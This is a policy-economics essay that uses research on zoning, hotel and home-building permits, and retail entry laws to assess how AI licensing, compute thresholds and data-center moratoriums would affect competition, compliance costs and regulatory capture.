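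Land-use rules can change demand for hotels as well as costs, so comparing strict counties with lenient ones isn't enough to measure the rules' effect. Protecting a fine view may attract tourists, and discouraging offices may keep business travelers away. Suzuki therefore estimated how a hotel's revenue depends on the number of rivals, then worked out what costs would explain the chains' decisions to open and close hotels. If a chain keeps passing up a county where a new hotel would earn well, opening one there is probably expensive. On average, the implied cost of opening a hotel was $3.7 million.

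Suzuki then compared these costs with a survey of local building rules. The most consistent results came from a measure of how many public bodies had to approve a project. Where this measure was one standard deviation higher, opening a hotel cost about 10 percent more and running one about 8 percent more. In a simulation of two chains in a county of median population, the higher costs under stricter rules reduced the average number of hotels from 2.0 to 1.7 and raised revenue per room by 5 to 6 percent.

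Yet in the simulation, the combined value of the chains' business in the county fell from $11.8 million to $9.0 million, because the added costs outweighed what they gained from weaker competition. The higher prices guests paid went toward building and running hotels under the stricter rules. A chain that had opened its hotels before the rules tightened might do better, since it would face fewer new competitors without having paid the higher entry costs.

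The results depend on strong assumptions. The survey covered rules for housing, not hotels, and Suzuki had no equivalent of the French elections to separate the effect of strict rules from their causes. A county where business is already expensive might loosen its rules to attract hotels, which would hide some of the rules' cost. The sample also leaves out counties where chains opened or closed fewer than four hotels, possibly including those where the rules kept hotels out entirely. The effect on running costs disappears when Suzuki adds other measures of regulation, though the effect on opening costs remains. Revenue per room can also rise because more rooms are filled, not just because prices are higher.

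Suzuki reached the same general conclusions in the version published in 2013. But the effect may not extend to every business. Suzuki's working paper mentions a study by Nishida of two convenience-store chains in Japan, which found no statistically significant effect of zoning on their costs. Zoning may restrict a small shop less than a hotel because the shop can fit into an existing street.

### Why American home builders stay small

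Permits do not seem to always favor large firms. American home building needs permission almost everywhere, yet well over 100,000 companies build single-family homes. About 40 percent of the people who work in that business are at firms with fewer than five employees, compared with 2 percent in manufacturing. D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues (2023), in *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*, argue that land-use regulation is part of the reason builders are so small.

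Some builders used to be much larger. In 1947, Levitt & Sons bought 1,400 acres of farmland on Long Island. It divided the work of building a house into 26 parts, gave each part its own team, and moved the teams from one nearly identical house to the next. By 1948 it was finishing more than 35 houses a day. Nationally, the number of homes built per construction worker rose steeply from the mid-1930s until about 1970, then fell as land-use rules spread. In a sample of counties with about half the US population, the largest 1 percent of projects supplied 37 percent of new single-family homes in 1950–51 and 24 percent in 2018–19.

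D’Amico and colleagues explain the change with a model in which officials are more likely to reject a large project than a small one. The chance of approval is

a(b) = (b₀ / b)^ρ

where b is the number of homes in the project, b₀ is a size small enough to be sure of approval, and ρ measures how strict the officials are, from 0 (they approve everything) to 1. Suppose b₀ is one home and ρ is 0.5. A project of four homes then has a 50 percent chance of approval, and a project of 100 homes has a 10 percent chance. On average, the small project yields two homes and the large one yields ten, so planning 25 times as many homes produces only five times as many.

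Builders respond by proposing smaller projects, which limits the size of their companies because a manager can supervise two sites with 100 houses each better than 100 sites with two houses each. A small company also has less reason to develop a better way of building, because it would use the improvement on fewer homes.

The data fit this account. Firms with at least 500 employees build about four times as many homes per employee as firms with fewer than 20. D'Amico and colleagues also compared metropolitan areas that differed on the Wharton regulation index by about as much as Atlanta and San Francisco do. In the stricter areas, the average building company's local operation took in 12 percent less revenue, and large firms' share of employment was about a third smaller.

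These are only correlations, however, and some builders may have grown because they were already productive. D'Amico and colleagues therefore had to assume how much of the link between size and productivity is caused by size. If half of it is, giving construction the same mix of firm sizes as manufacturing would raise the number of homes built per worker by about 60 percent. If only a tenth is, the gain would be 12 percent. The estimate also depends on the method of calculation. In the first version of their paper, D'Amico and colleagues also assumed one half but put the gain at 91 percent.

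D'Amico and colleagues point out that Atlanta has plenty of open land but its building projects are about as small as those elsewhere, so a shortage of land can't explain why American projects are small. Atlanta also has fairly light regulation, so strict local rules can't be the whole explanation either. Even in 1950, when Levitt was at its peak, the median project was a single house. Regulation may have stopped a few builders from becoming very large, but it may not be why most are tiny.

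### Blocking a rival and burdening each project

In the model, a cost of entering the business weighs most on small builders, so some of them leave and those that remain are normally larger. A large company has no such advantage when officials judge each project separately and are harder on big ones, because it has to win approval again at every site.

Because officials are harder on big projects, builders have a reason to keep projects small. A flat fee for each project would instead encourage them to put more homes on each site, so they pay it less often. Suzuki considered whether hotel chains might similarly open one large hotel instead of two small ones to need fewer approvals, but found no sign of it.

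Small firms don't guarantee strong competition, either. In the model, stricter rules for projects reduce both the number of builders and their average size, and raise home prices. Entry costs normally raise prices too, but D'Amico and colleagues expect bigger firms to invest more in technology, which would offset part of the harm. The Italian evidence gives some reason to doubt this, since the most protected retailers were less productive and less likely to buy software. Even a retailer large enough to profit from improving has less reason to do so when rivals can't open nearby.

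The French boards also judged one store at a time, so their rules formally burdened projects. But a single refusal could shut a rival out of a town's market, because a supermarket chain may want only one store there. A home builder who loses one site, by contrast, can look for another in the next suburb and sell to many of the same buyers. A permit's effect on competition therefore depends partly on how much of the market a single approval opens up.

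The effect on competition also depends on who has to apply. A supermarket that opened before the Loi Royer needed a board's consent only if it wanted to expand, while every large newcomer needed consent to open. Established home builders get much less protection of this kind, because they too need a new approval for each project.

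## Whether the land-use findings carry over to compute

How far the land-use research applies to AI depends on which features AI shares with the markets studied. Under the MONITOR Act, an AI developer would need approval for each new model, as a home builder does for each new project. But a single decision would determine whether the model could enter the US market at all, so in that respect the developer would be more like a French supermarket chain seeking permission for its only store in a town.

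### How compute differs from land

A local limit on compute should raise prices much less than a local limit on housing does. Nobody can make more land in San Francisco, and a cheap apartment in Atlanta doesn't help someone with a job in California. Manufacturers can make more chips, though, and if New York limits computing, a developer can train a model in Texas and still sell it in New York. The supply of compute still takes time to grow, because chip factories take years to build and the chips need buildings and electricity. Moving a training run also doesn't help if the license covers the model's release, since the developer then needs permission wherever it trained the model.

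A renter in Los Angeles needs an apartment nearby, but a business can download a Chinese model instead of paying for an American one. That limits what a licensed American company can charge. It also limits the safety benefit of licensing, because someone planning a cyberattack can download the same model. Congress could require approval for foreign models as well. If officials could enforce that, the license would protect the public better, but it would also shield incumbents from more competition.

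Zoning often caps quantity. A limit of one house per acre allows only ten houses on ten acres, even if an eleventh would be well designed. Most AI bills set standards instead. Gyourko and Krimmel's zoning tax is therefore a poor guide to what an AI license would cost, because much of it is the value of a right that the town has made scarce. Soltas and Gruber's permit premium is a better guide, because it mostly reflects time and trouble that AI developers would also face. The zoning tax is more relevant to the few AI rules that could limit quantity, such as the SAFE AI Act's clause on inputs or caps on chip exports.

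Almost anyone who builds needs permission, whereas a compute threshold exempts small developers, so supporters of licensing could argue that zoning is a misleading comparison. But the French and Italian retail laws also had thresholds, and prices still seem to have been higher where those laws were stricter. The exemption for small shops didn't fully protect shoppers, probably because a corner shop is a poor substitute for a supermarket. Likewise, exempting small AI models would protect customers only if those models were good enough to compete with the licensed ones. Otherwise, the exemption would spare start-ups the cost of compliance but do little to hold down the price of the best models.

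Homes also last much longer than models. Builders typically add only about 1 percent to the US housing stock each year, so a limit on building takes years to make homes scarce, and someone who already owns a house may profit from the limit for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so exempting models already on sale would give incumbents only a short advantage before they had to apply for approval too. But a slow or strict regulator could change the whole market within a year or so, since most of the leading models would have gone through its review by then. An AI incumbent's more durable advantages are its staff, customers, data centers and experience with the regulator.

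### A model of standards and quotas

Economists' usual model of competition among a few firms shows why it matters whether a rule is a standard or a quota. Suppose AI companies all sell the same service at a price of P = 100 − Q, where Q is the total number of units sold, and each unit costs 20 to supply. Each company decides how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given.

If its rivals together sell R units, a company that sells q units earns q(80 − R − q), which is highest when q is half of 80 − R. When n equal companies all do this, each sells 80/(n + 1) units and earns

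(80 / (n + 1))²

before fixed costs. Suppose the fixed cost, mainly for research and training, is 150 per company. With five companies, each earns 177.8, or 27.8 after the fixed cost. A sixth would bring earnings down to 130.6 each, which is less than 150, so it stays out.

| Rule | Companies | Price | Net profit per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 33.3 | 27.8 |
| Standard that costs each company 20 | 5 | 33.3 | 7.8 |
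| Standard that costs each company 50 | 4 | 36 | 56 |
| Quota of three, no compliance cost | 3 | 40 | 250 |

When compliance costs 20, all five companies can afford it. The cost is the same however much a company sells, so the price doesn't change and the incumbents pay the full cost out of their profits. Lobbying for this rule would therefore be against their financial interest.

When compliance costs each company 50, five companies would each run a loss of 22.2, so one leaves. The other four each sell more, at a price 8 percent higher, and each earns a profit of 56, twice what it made without the rule. The same kind of rule can therefore hurt or help incumbents, depending on whether it drives out a rival.

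A higher cost leaves the surviving companies better off only in some ranges. The fifth company leaves once the cost passes 27.8, and the remaining four are better off than before as long as it stays below 78.2. Between 78.2 and 106 they are worse off, despite having one fewer competitor. Above 106 another company leaves, and profits jump again. Predicting who would gain from an AI standard therefore requires knowing both what compliance costs and how close the weakest company is to leaving.

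A quota is much more profitable for companies than a standard. With three permits and no compliance cost, each holder nets 250, and the law keeps a fourth company out. A standard could also leave only three companies, but it would have to cost each of them more than 106, leaving each with less than 144. An outsider would pay up to 250 a year to take over one of the three permits, just as someone would pay for a permit on the lake.

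The quota also makes society richer overall in this model. The benefit to buyers, meaning the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, falls by 422, but the companies' combined profit rises by 611, partly because two fewer companies spend 150 each developing the same service. Someone who thinks the AI race is wasteful could take this as an argument for having fewer developers. That argument works only if the extra companies' research adds nothing, and even then buyers are worse off.

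### What the model leaves out

Because the numbers are invented, they illustrate a possible outcome without showing how likely it is. The model's biggest omission is innovation. It assumes a fourth or fifth company just adds more of the same service, but a real one might find a cheaper way to train models or build a better one. In that case the 150 it spends wouldn't be wasted, and losing the company could do much more harm than a price increase from 33.3 to 36. Protected companies could also put their extra profits into research, but the evidence on Italian retailers gives little reason to expect this.

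Real companies are also unequal. A leader that already runs extensive safety tests would spend less to meet a new standard than a rival starting from nothing. If the leader in the four-company case could comply for 10 while the others paid 50, it would net 96 instead of 56. The model also doesn't determine which of the five companies has to leave. In practice it would probably be the weakest, and that company would have reason to oppose the rule, so incumbents may not lobby as a group.

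Delay can matter more for a product with a short life. Waiting two months hardly matters for a house that will stand for 80 years, but a model that stays competitive for six months could lose a third of its useful life if only its developer has to wait. If every developer waits two months, each model still gets its six months, and most of the harm falls on users, who get each model two months late. Equal delays therefore threaten competition much less than delays that officials can shorten for companies they know.

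Open-weight models would limit the rent. Suppose customers could run an equally good free model on rented computers for 35 a unit. The three permit holders could then charge at most 35, down from 40, and each would net 175 instead of 250. Most of the price increase would disappear, though much of the rent would remain. If no open developer could meet the license's conditions, the price could go back up to 40.

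### Where land-use rules already limit compute

Land-use rules also apply to AI directly, because the chips go into data centers, which need planning permission. Loudoun County in Northern Virginia, the center of the US industry, used to let developers build data centers by right in some districts. In March 2025 its supervisors voted 7–2 to require a special exception instead, which involves a staff review and hearings before the planning commission and the board, according to McGuireWoods' *Loudoun County Eliminates By-Right Use for Data Centers, Increasing Development Hurdles*.

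In November 2026 the board went further and paused the process altogether. The pause lasts 10 months according to *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (Yurrita, 2026), but 12 months according to *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* (Cornfield, 2026), which reports that it also covers electrical substations. Neighboring Prince William County had voted in September to require special permits for new data centers outside designated zones (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

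States have also restricted new data centers. In July, New York paused permits for up to a year for data centers that draw 50 megawatts or more, according to Jackson and Bernard's *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026). DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes a de facto moratorium in Oregon. Texas stopped connecting new data centers to the grid while it audits roughly 1,800 projects, according to the property consultancy Altus Group. In June, voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers with 86 percent of the vote, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground*.

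Local moratoriums on new data centers seem to have held back little computing so far, although a moratorium is a quota of zero on new projects and might be expected to create large rents. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports on a project-by-project audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Developers had planned about 21 gigawatts of data centers in areas with moratoriums, and SemiAnalysis found that only 2.3 gigawatts was likely to be late, equal to about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts expected to open in 2027. Most moratoriums did not cover the planned site, began after the developer had its permit, or would end before the developer needed one.

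The audit left out the Texas pause, which affects requests for 474 gigawatts. That figure greatly overstates what the pause could stop, because it is far more than the Texas grid could deliver and many of the requests will probably never become data centers. Even so, the pause could have a larger effect than all the local moratoriums combined if the audit takes a long time.

Other counts differ from SemiAnalysis's mostly because they measure something else. In an earlier report, Tom's Hardware said that opponents had blocked more than 75 projects, worth $130 billion, in the first four months of 2026. Residents can defeat a project without a moratorium, and the developer may then build it somewhere else. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) covers moratoriums themselves and reports far fewer than 300. The National League of Cities had found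 at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully, although its list was incomplete.

Data-center limits should matter less than housing limits, mainly because companies can build data centers elsewhere. Investors told Axios that plenty of states would still allow new projects or expansions (*Data center investors are overlooking the political risks*, 2026). Vincent's *CBRE* (2026), an article on research by the property company of that name, reports that Atlanta had overtaken Northern Virginia in data-center construction by the first half of 2026. However, moving works less well as more places adopt limits. If most states with spare electricity followed New York, the remaining sites would become scarce, much as building plots are in San Francisco.

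Limits on buildings are also a poor substitute for compute thresholds. Suppose an A100 chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw 1 kilowatt. A 49-megawatt data center, just small enough to be exempt from New York's pause, could run 49,000 of them. At their rated speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 11 weeks, and newer chips would take less time. A much larger data center that only streams films would still need the state's permission.

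### What an approved site is worth

Local limits tend to favor whoever applied early, much as the Loi Royer favored supermarkets that were already open. Loudoun's 2025 rules exempted many projects whose developers had applied before February 12 of that year, and Prince William's new rules don't affect data centers that are built, under construction or covered by an existing site plan. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide ban because it didn't exempt a project already under development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*.

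Virginia has 371 operating data centers with a capacity of about 17 gigawatts and 438 planned projects with about 36 gigawatts, according to Commercial Observer's *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses*. A state senator proposed a three-year moratorium in October. If it passed and stopped most of the planned projects, owners of existing data centers would avoid competition in the state from sites with twice their combined capacity.

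Buyers are paying a lot for land suitable for data centers. CRE Daily's *Data Center Site Demand Fuels Surging US Land Prices* reports that data centers accounted for 30 percent of US spending on development land in the first quarter of 2026, up from 19 percent a year earlier. Buyers spent $3.3 billion on 16 parcels, an average of about $206 million each. According to The Real Deal's *Developers chase powered land as next frontier* (2025), two investment firms had set up a $400 million venture to buy land with access to power, which they called the "key scarce input". Space in existing data centers is also scarce. CBRE found that 1.4 percent of capacity in the main US markets was vacant in the first half of 2026.

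These prices don't show what planning permission alone is worth, because the buyers are also paying for electricity. According to Fortune (2026), Morgan Stanley projected that US data centers would be 38 gigawatts short of power between 2026 and 2028, and estimated that the wait for a grid connection in some regions is already five to seven years. *When power becomes the property*, by the property broker Kidder Mathews, attributes the premium on "powered land" to a contracted path to grid capacity, not just to zoning. That contract generally doesn't pass to a new owner automatically, and leaving it early can cost more than the land. A plot with planning permission but no power may be worth little to a data-center developer.

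The terms of sale are better evidence that permission itself has value. Torys' *Approaching US data centers in a new political environment* (2026) advises investors to look for contracts that let either side withdraw if the zoning is not approved, and says some buyers may want the same right if a state imposes a moratorium like New York's. Investors would have little reason to negotiate over these risks if they could easily find another site.

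Approval can also be less secure than it looks, which should lower its price. Loudoun exempted 23 unbuilt data centers from its 2025 rules, but two supervisors later proposed requiring hearings and a final vote for them. The board postponed the decision to avoid lawsuits, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*. If permission adds $100 million to a site's value and there is a 20 percent chance that the county will revoke it, a buyer who doesn't mind the risk would pay only $80 million for the permission.

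Loudoun's cutoff date could help researchers isolate the value of permission. They could compare sites whose developers applied just before February 12, 2025 with similar sites nearby that missed the date, since both groups face the same shortage of electricity. The early applicants may have owned better land, so researchers would also need to check prices from before the change, as Soltas and Gruber did in Los Angeles.

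If approved data center sites do earn extra profit because they are scarce, that profit goes to their owners, often landlords or cloud companies. Google owns data centers and trains its own models, so it could gain both from limits on building and from a license that kept rivals out. A developer that rents its computing power might gain from the license, but scarcer data centers would raise its costs.

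## Who crosses the thresholds and what compliance costs

Whether an AI license would drive out a rival depends on how many developers need one and how much it costs to get. Lawmakers have chosen cut-offs that differ tenfold in compute and by much more in the size of company they cover.

### The cut-offs in laws and bills

Most of the rules start at 10^25 or 10^26 training operations. American rules often add a revenue or spending test, so that a small company with a large model has fewer obligations than a big company.

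| Law or bill | Training compute | Revenue or spending |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | No test |
| US executive order of 2023 (revoked) | Over 10^26 | No test |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Over 10^26 | Training cost over $100 million |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
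| FRONTIER Act (July 2026), all frontier developers | Over 10^26 | No test |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Over 10^26 | Over three years, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Over 10^26 | Over three years, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending |

The FRONTIER figures come from the July U.S. House text, which Trahan has since revised. According to Sacks, Anthropic's draft bill would start at 10^25. 24/7 Wall St. reports that he said some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", so he objects partly to where the threshold is set.

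A federal draft from June 2026 put its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, ArcaMax reported. A lab that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would have been exempt from those duties. The July bill also counts spending, and its lower revenue test averages about $17 million a year. A rich lab would therefore need a published safety plan and an annual audit soon after it began selling a product. Until then, it would have only the lighter reporting duties that come with crossing the 10^26 threshold.

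It is harder to tell which companies the other two federal bills would cover. Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act, carried by Targeted News Service, describes its target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The announcement of the SAFE AI Act from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs refers to "frontier models" but gives no number, and one of the sponsors, Representative Don Beyer, was still asking experts for comments on the text. Neither announcement makes clear whether a company that spends $100 million on a model would be covered. This matters most for the MONITOR Act, because a covered company couldn't release its model without approval.

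The EU's threshold is somewhat flexible. A model trained with more than 10^25 operations is only presumed to pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission can also designate a model below that line. But Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the threshold to largely determine which models officials look at in practice, because they have few staff and need some way to choose.

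Laws also count operations differently. The usual published estimate covers only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data. The July FRONTIER text adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the EU also includes compute used to generate artificial training data. A developer that spent 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would cross the FRONTIER threshold, but an outsider relying on the pre-training estimate would think it exempt.

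### How many models and developers are covered

In June 2025, Epoch AI counted more than 30 publicly announced models, from 12 developers, above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. It estimated that xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest models of that summer, used about 5 × 10^26, fifty times that threshold. Far fewer companies had reached 10^26. When the Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule under the 2023 executive order, it assumed that at most 15 companies would have to report, including owners of very large computing clusters.

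These counts are old by the industry's standards, and Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected them to grow quickly. They projected how much compute developers would use for training and assumed that developers would divide it among large and small models much as they had in the past. They forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26 (both ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals). They also expected the number of new models crossing the thresholds to rise each year.

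The number of models determines the regulator's workload. If half of the models above 10^26 came out in 2028, an agency that had to approve each one would receive between 22 and 74 applications that year, or one every five to sixteen days. An agency with a few dozen qualified testers might manage 22 applications a year, but probably not 74.

The number of developers matters more for competition than the number of models. Epoch AI's count averages two or three models per developer. If that ratio held, the forecast for 10^25 would mean 40 to 120 companies, though the true number is probably lower because the leaders release new models so often. Even 40 is far more than the roughly five companies likely to meet the FRONTIER Act's "very large" test. Supporters' claim that licensing would affect only a few very rich firms is right for a threshold like the Act's, but would soon be wrong for a fixed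 threshold of 10^25.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used in the largest training run so far. It would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. But a developer's duties would depend on the size of its rivals' training runs, which they may not disclose.

### The price of a run and the price of compliance

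Training costs are fairly easy to estimate. Suppose each chip completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the rated speed of Nvidia's H100. A run of 10^26 operations then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the chip time costs $139 million. A run of 10^25 operations costs a tenth as much, or $13.9 million.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published figures that suggest these assumptions are realistic. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, it said training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of about $5.6 million. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the 6ND rule the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Each chip therefore did about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second. At the same cost per operation, reaching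 10^25 would cost about $17 million.

Compliance costs are harder to estimate, because no American developer has yet been through a statutory licensing process. If compliance cost $5 million, it would add 3.6 percent to the cost of a 10^26 run and 36 percent to the cost of a 10^25 run. The smaller increase is unlikely to change anyone's plans, but the larger one might well stop a company that was unsure whether to train the model.

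Judging by the costs of other rules, $5 million seems too high for disclosure but plausible for approval. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reporting rule would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year. At $200 an hour, that is $1 million, or less than $70,000 for each of 15 companies. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company starting from nothing would pay between €193,000 and €330,000 to set up the quality management system that the AI Act requires for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Drug approval is more expensive. The FDA charged about $4.3 million in fiscal 2025 just to review a new drug application with clinical data, and the company also has to pay for the clinical trials, which usually cost far more.

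Comparing the compliance cost with a single training run exaggerates the burden, since a developer also pays researchers and runs many experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, mostly on experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models. If the final run is a fifth of what a developer spends on a model, the $5 million compliance cost is about 7 percent of that spending at 10^25 operations and less than 1 percent at 10^26.

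Waiting could cost more than the paperwork. A start-up that spends $10 million a month on salaries and rented chips would spend $20 million during a two-month review, four times the assumed compliance bill.

The FRONTIER Act's size tests limit this problem. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, so $5 million a year is at most 1.5 percent of that spending. For a "very large" developer, the ceiling is 0.15 percent. These ceilings don't depend on the price of chips, as they would under a rule based only on compute.

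### Why a fixed threshold reaches more companies over time

Sacks expects ordinary firms to cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, the 10^26 run that costs $139 million today will cost $35 million in four years and $14 million in a little under seven. Under the same law, a $5 million compliance bill would rise from 3.6 percent of the run's cost to 14 percent after four years.

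Training compute for notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. If that pace continued, a threshold set at the compute used in the largest training run would be only a tenth of the compute used in the largest run about 18 months later. A license meant for the leading developers would increasingly apply to followers, who have less money and whose models add less to the danger.

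The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047 warned the bill could become obsolete because regulators couldn't add other measures to its threshold. Letting officials change the number might help, but it matters whether they can raise it or lower it.

The July FRONTIER text allows officials to raise the threshold but not to lower it. The official in charge would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, and an increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. At recent rates of growth, the computing power used in the largest training run could increase twentyfold between reviews. The official would also have to consider improvements in both chips and algorithms. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold, to spare companies behind the leaders, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Under the July text, an official who found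 that dangerous models fell below the 10^26 threshold would need a new act of Congress to cover them.

### How capable models stay below the line

Distillation is probably the cheapest way to get a capable model without crossing a threshold. In January 2025, DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on them. One, based on Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests.

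The fine-tuning took very little compute. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, it took about 1.6 × 10^21 operations. At the speed and price assumed above, that is roughly 1,100 chip-hours, or a little over $2,000. Alibaba's original training run used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, so even the two together are well below the EU's threshold. Adding the compute that R1 used to write the examples would hardly change the total. The total would rise substantially only if it included R1's own training, and under that rule almost any model that learned from a frontier model's output might need a license.

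Lawmakers have tried to write rules for modified models. SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, about 19,000 times what this example needed. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model, but only if the computing cost more than $5 million. Lowering these limits enough to cover a $2,000 project would also regulate university laboratories and hobbyists.

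A developer can also get better answers by letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it. Caputo argued in early 2025 that a shift to this method could undermine thresholds altogether. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs. If larger runs no longer decided who led, many more companies might produce frontier models, and regulators would no longer have a short list of firms to rely on.

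Developers have kept increasing their training compute since then, and a growing share of it has gone into reinforcement learning. The FRONTIER text counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold but not the computation used to produce each answer. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10^12 operations to produce a token, so a chain of reasoning 100,000 tokens long takes about 2 × 10^17, or one five-hundred-millionth of the threshold. A developer could let its model reason a hundred times longer on hard problems without changing the total counted under the law.

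Finally, thresholds apply to individual models, while customers increasingly use systems that combine several. A company could train ten specialized models with 5 × 10^25 operations each and have them work together. The total would be five times the FRONTIER threshold, but no single model would cross it. The company might meet the bill's revenue and spending tests, but these apply only to a company that has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations.

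### What fixed costs and cut-offs did in other industries

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that regulators began to enforce in May 2018, applies to companies of every size. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside vendors that supply them with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. A week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent, largely because Google and Facebook gained share relative to other vendors.

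By the end of 2018, both changes had faded overall, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. This suggests that concentration depends on how seriously companies take enforcement. Even small vendors that could afford the legal fees could lose business, because a website could get into trouble over a vendor's use of personal data and a familiar name may have seemed safer. A bank choosing an AI supplier might similarly prefer a company that has passed several reviews to a start-up awaiting its first.

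American cement is a closer parallel to frontier AI because plants are very expensive and each region has only a few producers. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act added new permit and certification requirements for plants. In *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, Ryan (2012) used producers' decisions to build, expand and close plants to estimate their costs before and after the change, and found that the cost of entering the market had risen significantly. Ryan estimated the resulting combined loss to buyers and producers at $810 million to $3.2 billion, not counting the benefits of cleaner air.

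Ryan found that existing producers gained from the amendments, because the higher cost of entry kept out some new competitors. An ordinary estimate of compliance costs would have concluded that the amendments hurt them. The same reversal appears in the simple model of standards and quotas when a fifth company leaves the market. Ryan's result depends on a complex model and on comparing two periods that may have differed in other ways. But it is good reason to distrust any estimate of an AI license's cost that counts existing developers' bills but leaves out companies that never start.

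Cut-offs can also discourage firms from growing, as economists have found in France. Many French labor laws apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, which must, for example, set up a works council and follow a formal plan for large layoffs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that an unusually large number of firms stop just short of 50. They estimated that the laws cost firms above the line the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the total loss at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Small firms gained, while workers lost the most and large firms lost somewhat less.

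The harm came largely from productive firms that stayed small or grew less than they otherwise would have. The estimate of the national loss depends heavily on assumptions about wages, but a simple count of firms shows the clustering below 50 employees.

An AI developer would find it even easier to stop just below a threshold, because the last few operations add little to performance. Denain estimates that scores on a science test rise by 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to just under 10^26 would lower the score by about one point. The developer would also save about $28 million in chip time and avoid the cost of compliance and the wait for approval. Cutting a run in half to get below the threshold would lower the score by between three and four points, which a company trying to overtake the leader might not accept.

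Companies are less likely to deliberately stay below a revenue threshold. Few would turn away customers to keep revenue under $500 million a year when the duties cost about 1 percent of that. A compute threshold is therefore more likely to hold back the followers that could challenge the leader, even if every start-up is exempt. Researchers could check whether models begin to cluster just under 10^26 operations, but they would need developers to disclose their compute.

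## Who influences permit rules, in land use and in AI

Raising a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 operations could exempt dozens of companies from licensing, so companies have good reason to try to influence whoever sets it. Economists have argued since the 1970s about how often such efforts succeed. Land use offers some of the best records of who tries to influence permits and what they gain.

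### Theories of capture and rent-seeking

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their regulation, and that governments design and run it mainly for the industries' benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 130 million households $2 a year and passes the money to ten companies. Each company gains $26 million a year, enough to justify hiring a lobbyist, but few people would spend an evening reading about a $2 loss. Stigler looked for this pattern in the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were stricter where farmers owned few trucks, and where railroads carried freight over short distances and so had the most business to lose to trucks.

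Sam Peltzman added in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976) that a regulator also needs the support of customers, and so will rarely give an industry everything it wants. The simple AI market used earlier, where P = 100 − Q and each unit costs 20 to supply, can illustrate this. If the companies acted as one, they would charge 60. Suppose instead that a regulator sets the price and treats a dollar of company profit as worth w dollars of benefit to buyers. Ignoring fixed costs, the regulator will maximize

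w(P − 20)(100 − P) + (100 − P)²/2

where the first term is the weighted profit and the second is the buyers' benefit. The best price for the regulator is (120w − 100)/(2w − 1). If w is 1, the price is 20, the same as the cost. If w is 2, the price is about 47, so even a regulator who counts profits double stops well short of what the companies want.

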